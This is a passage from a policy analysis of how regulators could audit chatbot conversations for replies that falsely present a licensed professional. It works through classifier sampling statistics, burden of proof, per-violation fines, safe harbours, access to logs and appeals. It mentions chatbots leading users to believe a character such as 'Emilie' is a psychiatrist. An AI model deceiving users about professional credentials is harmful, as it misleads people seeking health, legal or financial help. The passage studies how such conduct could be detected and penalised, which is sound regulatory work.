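To apply the amended clause, reviewers could follow Ofcom's sequence and start with the easiest question, which is whether a licensed professional wrote or approved the answer. For most chatbots, the company can immediately confirm that no professional did. Reviewers would then decide what an ordinary user would believe, and finally whether an exception applies. They should record their answer to each question so that an appeal can deal only with the one in dispute.

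### Auditing 100,000 outputs

Suppose a regulator takes a random sample of 100,000 replies from one company's conversations about health, law and money. Unknown to anyone, 500 of them break the amended clause. A semantic classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1 percent sorts them:

| | Breaks the clause | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 995 | 1,445 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 98,505 | 98,555 |
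| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

People then read all 1,445 flagged replies with their context. At a minute each, this takes about 24 hours, compared with almost 1,700 hours for the whole sample. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm 450 violations and clear the other 995. If they wrongly confirmed 5 percent of those 995, they would add about 50 false violations. Two reviewers should therefore judge each reply separately, and a third should decide when they disagree.

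The classifier has also missed 50 violations. To look for them, the regulator has people read 1,000 of the unflagged replies, chosen at random. The chance that this check finds none is about

(1 − 50 ÷ 98,555)^1,000 ≈ 0.60.

A clean check therefore does not show that the classifier missed nothing. If the regulator finds no violations in 1,000 unflagged replies, it can be 95 percent confident only that the unflagged pile contains fewer than about 300. If it finds one, the usual estimate is 99 in the pile, because each reply checked represents almost 99 in the pile. No possible result would give an estimate of 50, the true number. The regulator would have to read about 5,700 unflagged replies to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one violation.

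The regulator could instead estimate the total from the classifier's measured recall. If the classifier had caught 180 of 200 known violations in an earlier test, the estimate would be 450 ÷ 0.9 = 500, with a range of roughly 480 to 530. This range is much narrower, but it depends on the 200 violations being typical. Testers would have to check about 40,000 randomly chosen replies to find that many in ordinary traffic, so they would be tempted to write their own examples. If those were more obvious than real violations, the measured recall would be too high.

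### What the audit can prove

The 450 confirmed violations show that this company is over the limit. They make up 0.45 percent of the sample, and after allowing for chance, the rate across all its relevant conversations is at least about 0.41 percent, or about four times the limit. Counting the missed violations would only raise the rate. Under the sample clause, the company would then have to prove that it took reasonable care, which is fair because the company has the test results, internal warnings and records of repairs.

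The same audit cannot show that a company with a lower rate complies. Suppose reviewers confirm only 80 violations at another company, or 0.08 percent, and find none among 1,000 unflagged replies. The unflagged replies could still contain almost 300 violations, which would bring the total rate to nearly 0.4 percent. The audit therefore doesn't establish whether the company is over or under the limit. Whoever has the burden of proof loses, so the legislature has to assign it expressly. In the sample clause, the regulator must prove that the rate is over the limit.

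A flag that nobody has reviewed is weak evidence about a single reply. Only 450 of the 1,445 flags (31 percent) are correct, while civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. Ofcom also tells services that another party's suspicion is not by itself reasonable grounds to infer an offence. The software should therefore only select replies for people to review.

### Fines and safe harbours

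At $5,000 for each confirmed violation, the company would owe $2.25 million. If the regulator had sampled 200,000 replies, it would have found about 900 violations and doubled the fine for the same conduct. When a fine is charged for each violation found in a sample, the total therefore depends on how many replies the regulator samples.

The regulator could instead estimate the violations in all the company's traffic. If the company sends 10 million relevant replies a month, a rate of 0.41 percent means 41,000 violations and a fine of $205 million, mostly for replies that nobody has read. American officials already estimate a doctor's total Medicare overpayment from a sample of claims, and they usually demand an amount near the low end of the estimated range. But they are recovering money the doctor should not have received, whereas the $5,000 fine per violation is an amount that someone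 chose. It would be more sensible to base a chatbot company's fine on the violation rate, how long it lasted and the company's revenue.

Payments per violation make more sense when a particular user sues. The model bill by Winters and colleagues caps fixed damages for false professional claims at a total of $5,000 per user, unless the user's actual losses are higher. This avoids the uncertainty in California's SB 243 about what counts as one violation. The model bill also makes providers liable for injuries even if they took all reasonable care, so being careful would not protect a company from either kind of lawsuit.

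A safe harbour protects a company from penalties if it meets conditions set in advance. The check of 1,000 unflagged replies would be a poor condition, because the company with 500 violations would pass it 60 percent of the time. A better condition would require outside reviewers to read 3,000 randomly chosen replies, flagged or not, and find no violations. Meeting it would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 replies violated the rule. The company in the example would almost certainly fail.

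Companies that comply with the limit would sometimes fail too. A company with a true rate of 0.01 percent, a tenth of the limit, would pass about 74 percent of the time. It could reduce the risk of failing by paying for a larger sample. With 10,000 replies, the rule could allow up to four violations at the same level of confidence, and this company would almost always pass. The safe harbour should not protect a company from liability for faults it already knew about, or from a user's claim for actual losses.

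### Access to logs

Reviewers can do none of this unless they can see the conversations, including the character's profile and any on-screen notices. The People-First bill lets users download their own logs, which helps those who want to sue. But someone who still believes Emilie is a psychiatrist has no reason to complain, so a regulator cannot estimate a rate from complaints.

The same bill bars government bodies from demanding chat logs without a wiretap warrant, which protects people who tell chatbots about their illnesses or legal troubles. But such warrants normally target particular suspects, so an attorney general could not use one to obtain a random sample of 100,000 conversations. A legislature could let an independent auditor draw the sample, remove names and read the replies, then give the regulator the counts and the anonymised violations. Ofcom's limit on reading earlier messages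 would suit this work. Reviewers could start with the few messages before a flagged reply and open more only when they cannot decide without them.

The law also has to deal with missing records. If the company cannot produce 2,000 of the 100,000 replies, the gap is four times the true number of violations. Ignoring it would reward a company for losing its worst conversations, but treating every missing reply as a violation would raise the confirmed rate from 0.45 to about 2.4 percent. Appeals Centre Europe's default decisions take the second approach, and they put pressure on platforms but reveal nothing about the content. A fairer rule would excuse gaps the company can explain, such as deletions that users requested. A company that cannot explain the rest could lose its safe harbour, but the regulator should not fine it for violations nobody has seen.

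### Appeals

The company should receive all 450 confirmed violations, with the reviewers' reasons, and be able to appeal to a panel that took no part in the audit. Suppose it appeals 60 and wins 35, a success rate of 58 percent, which is similar to the EU's. The total falls only to 415, still far over the limit. The panel should also recheck some violations that the company did not contest and some replies that the reviewers cleared, so that it doesn't correct mistakes only in the company's favour.

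Users also need a way to appeal, both when the company rejects their report of a fake professional and when it blocks lawful fiction. The EU bodies hear complaints about content that platforms left up as well as content they removed. Users have to be able to find the procedure too. In November 2026 the Commission bound Meta to its promise that users could reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

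The panel's decisions should bind the company and the regulator unless a court overturns them, because companies can ignore decisions that aren't binding. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90 percent of cases, but Meta did so in only about 13 percent. The panel should also publish its reasons without identifying users, so that each decision becomes an official example. If a decision settles an open question, such as whether "I have seen many cases like yours" implies a licence, the regulator should fine companies only for replies sent after the decision is published.
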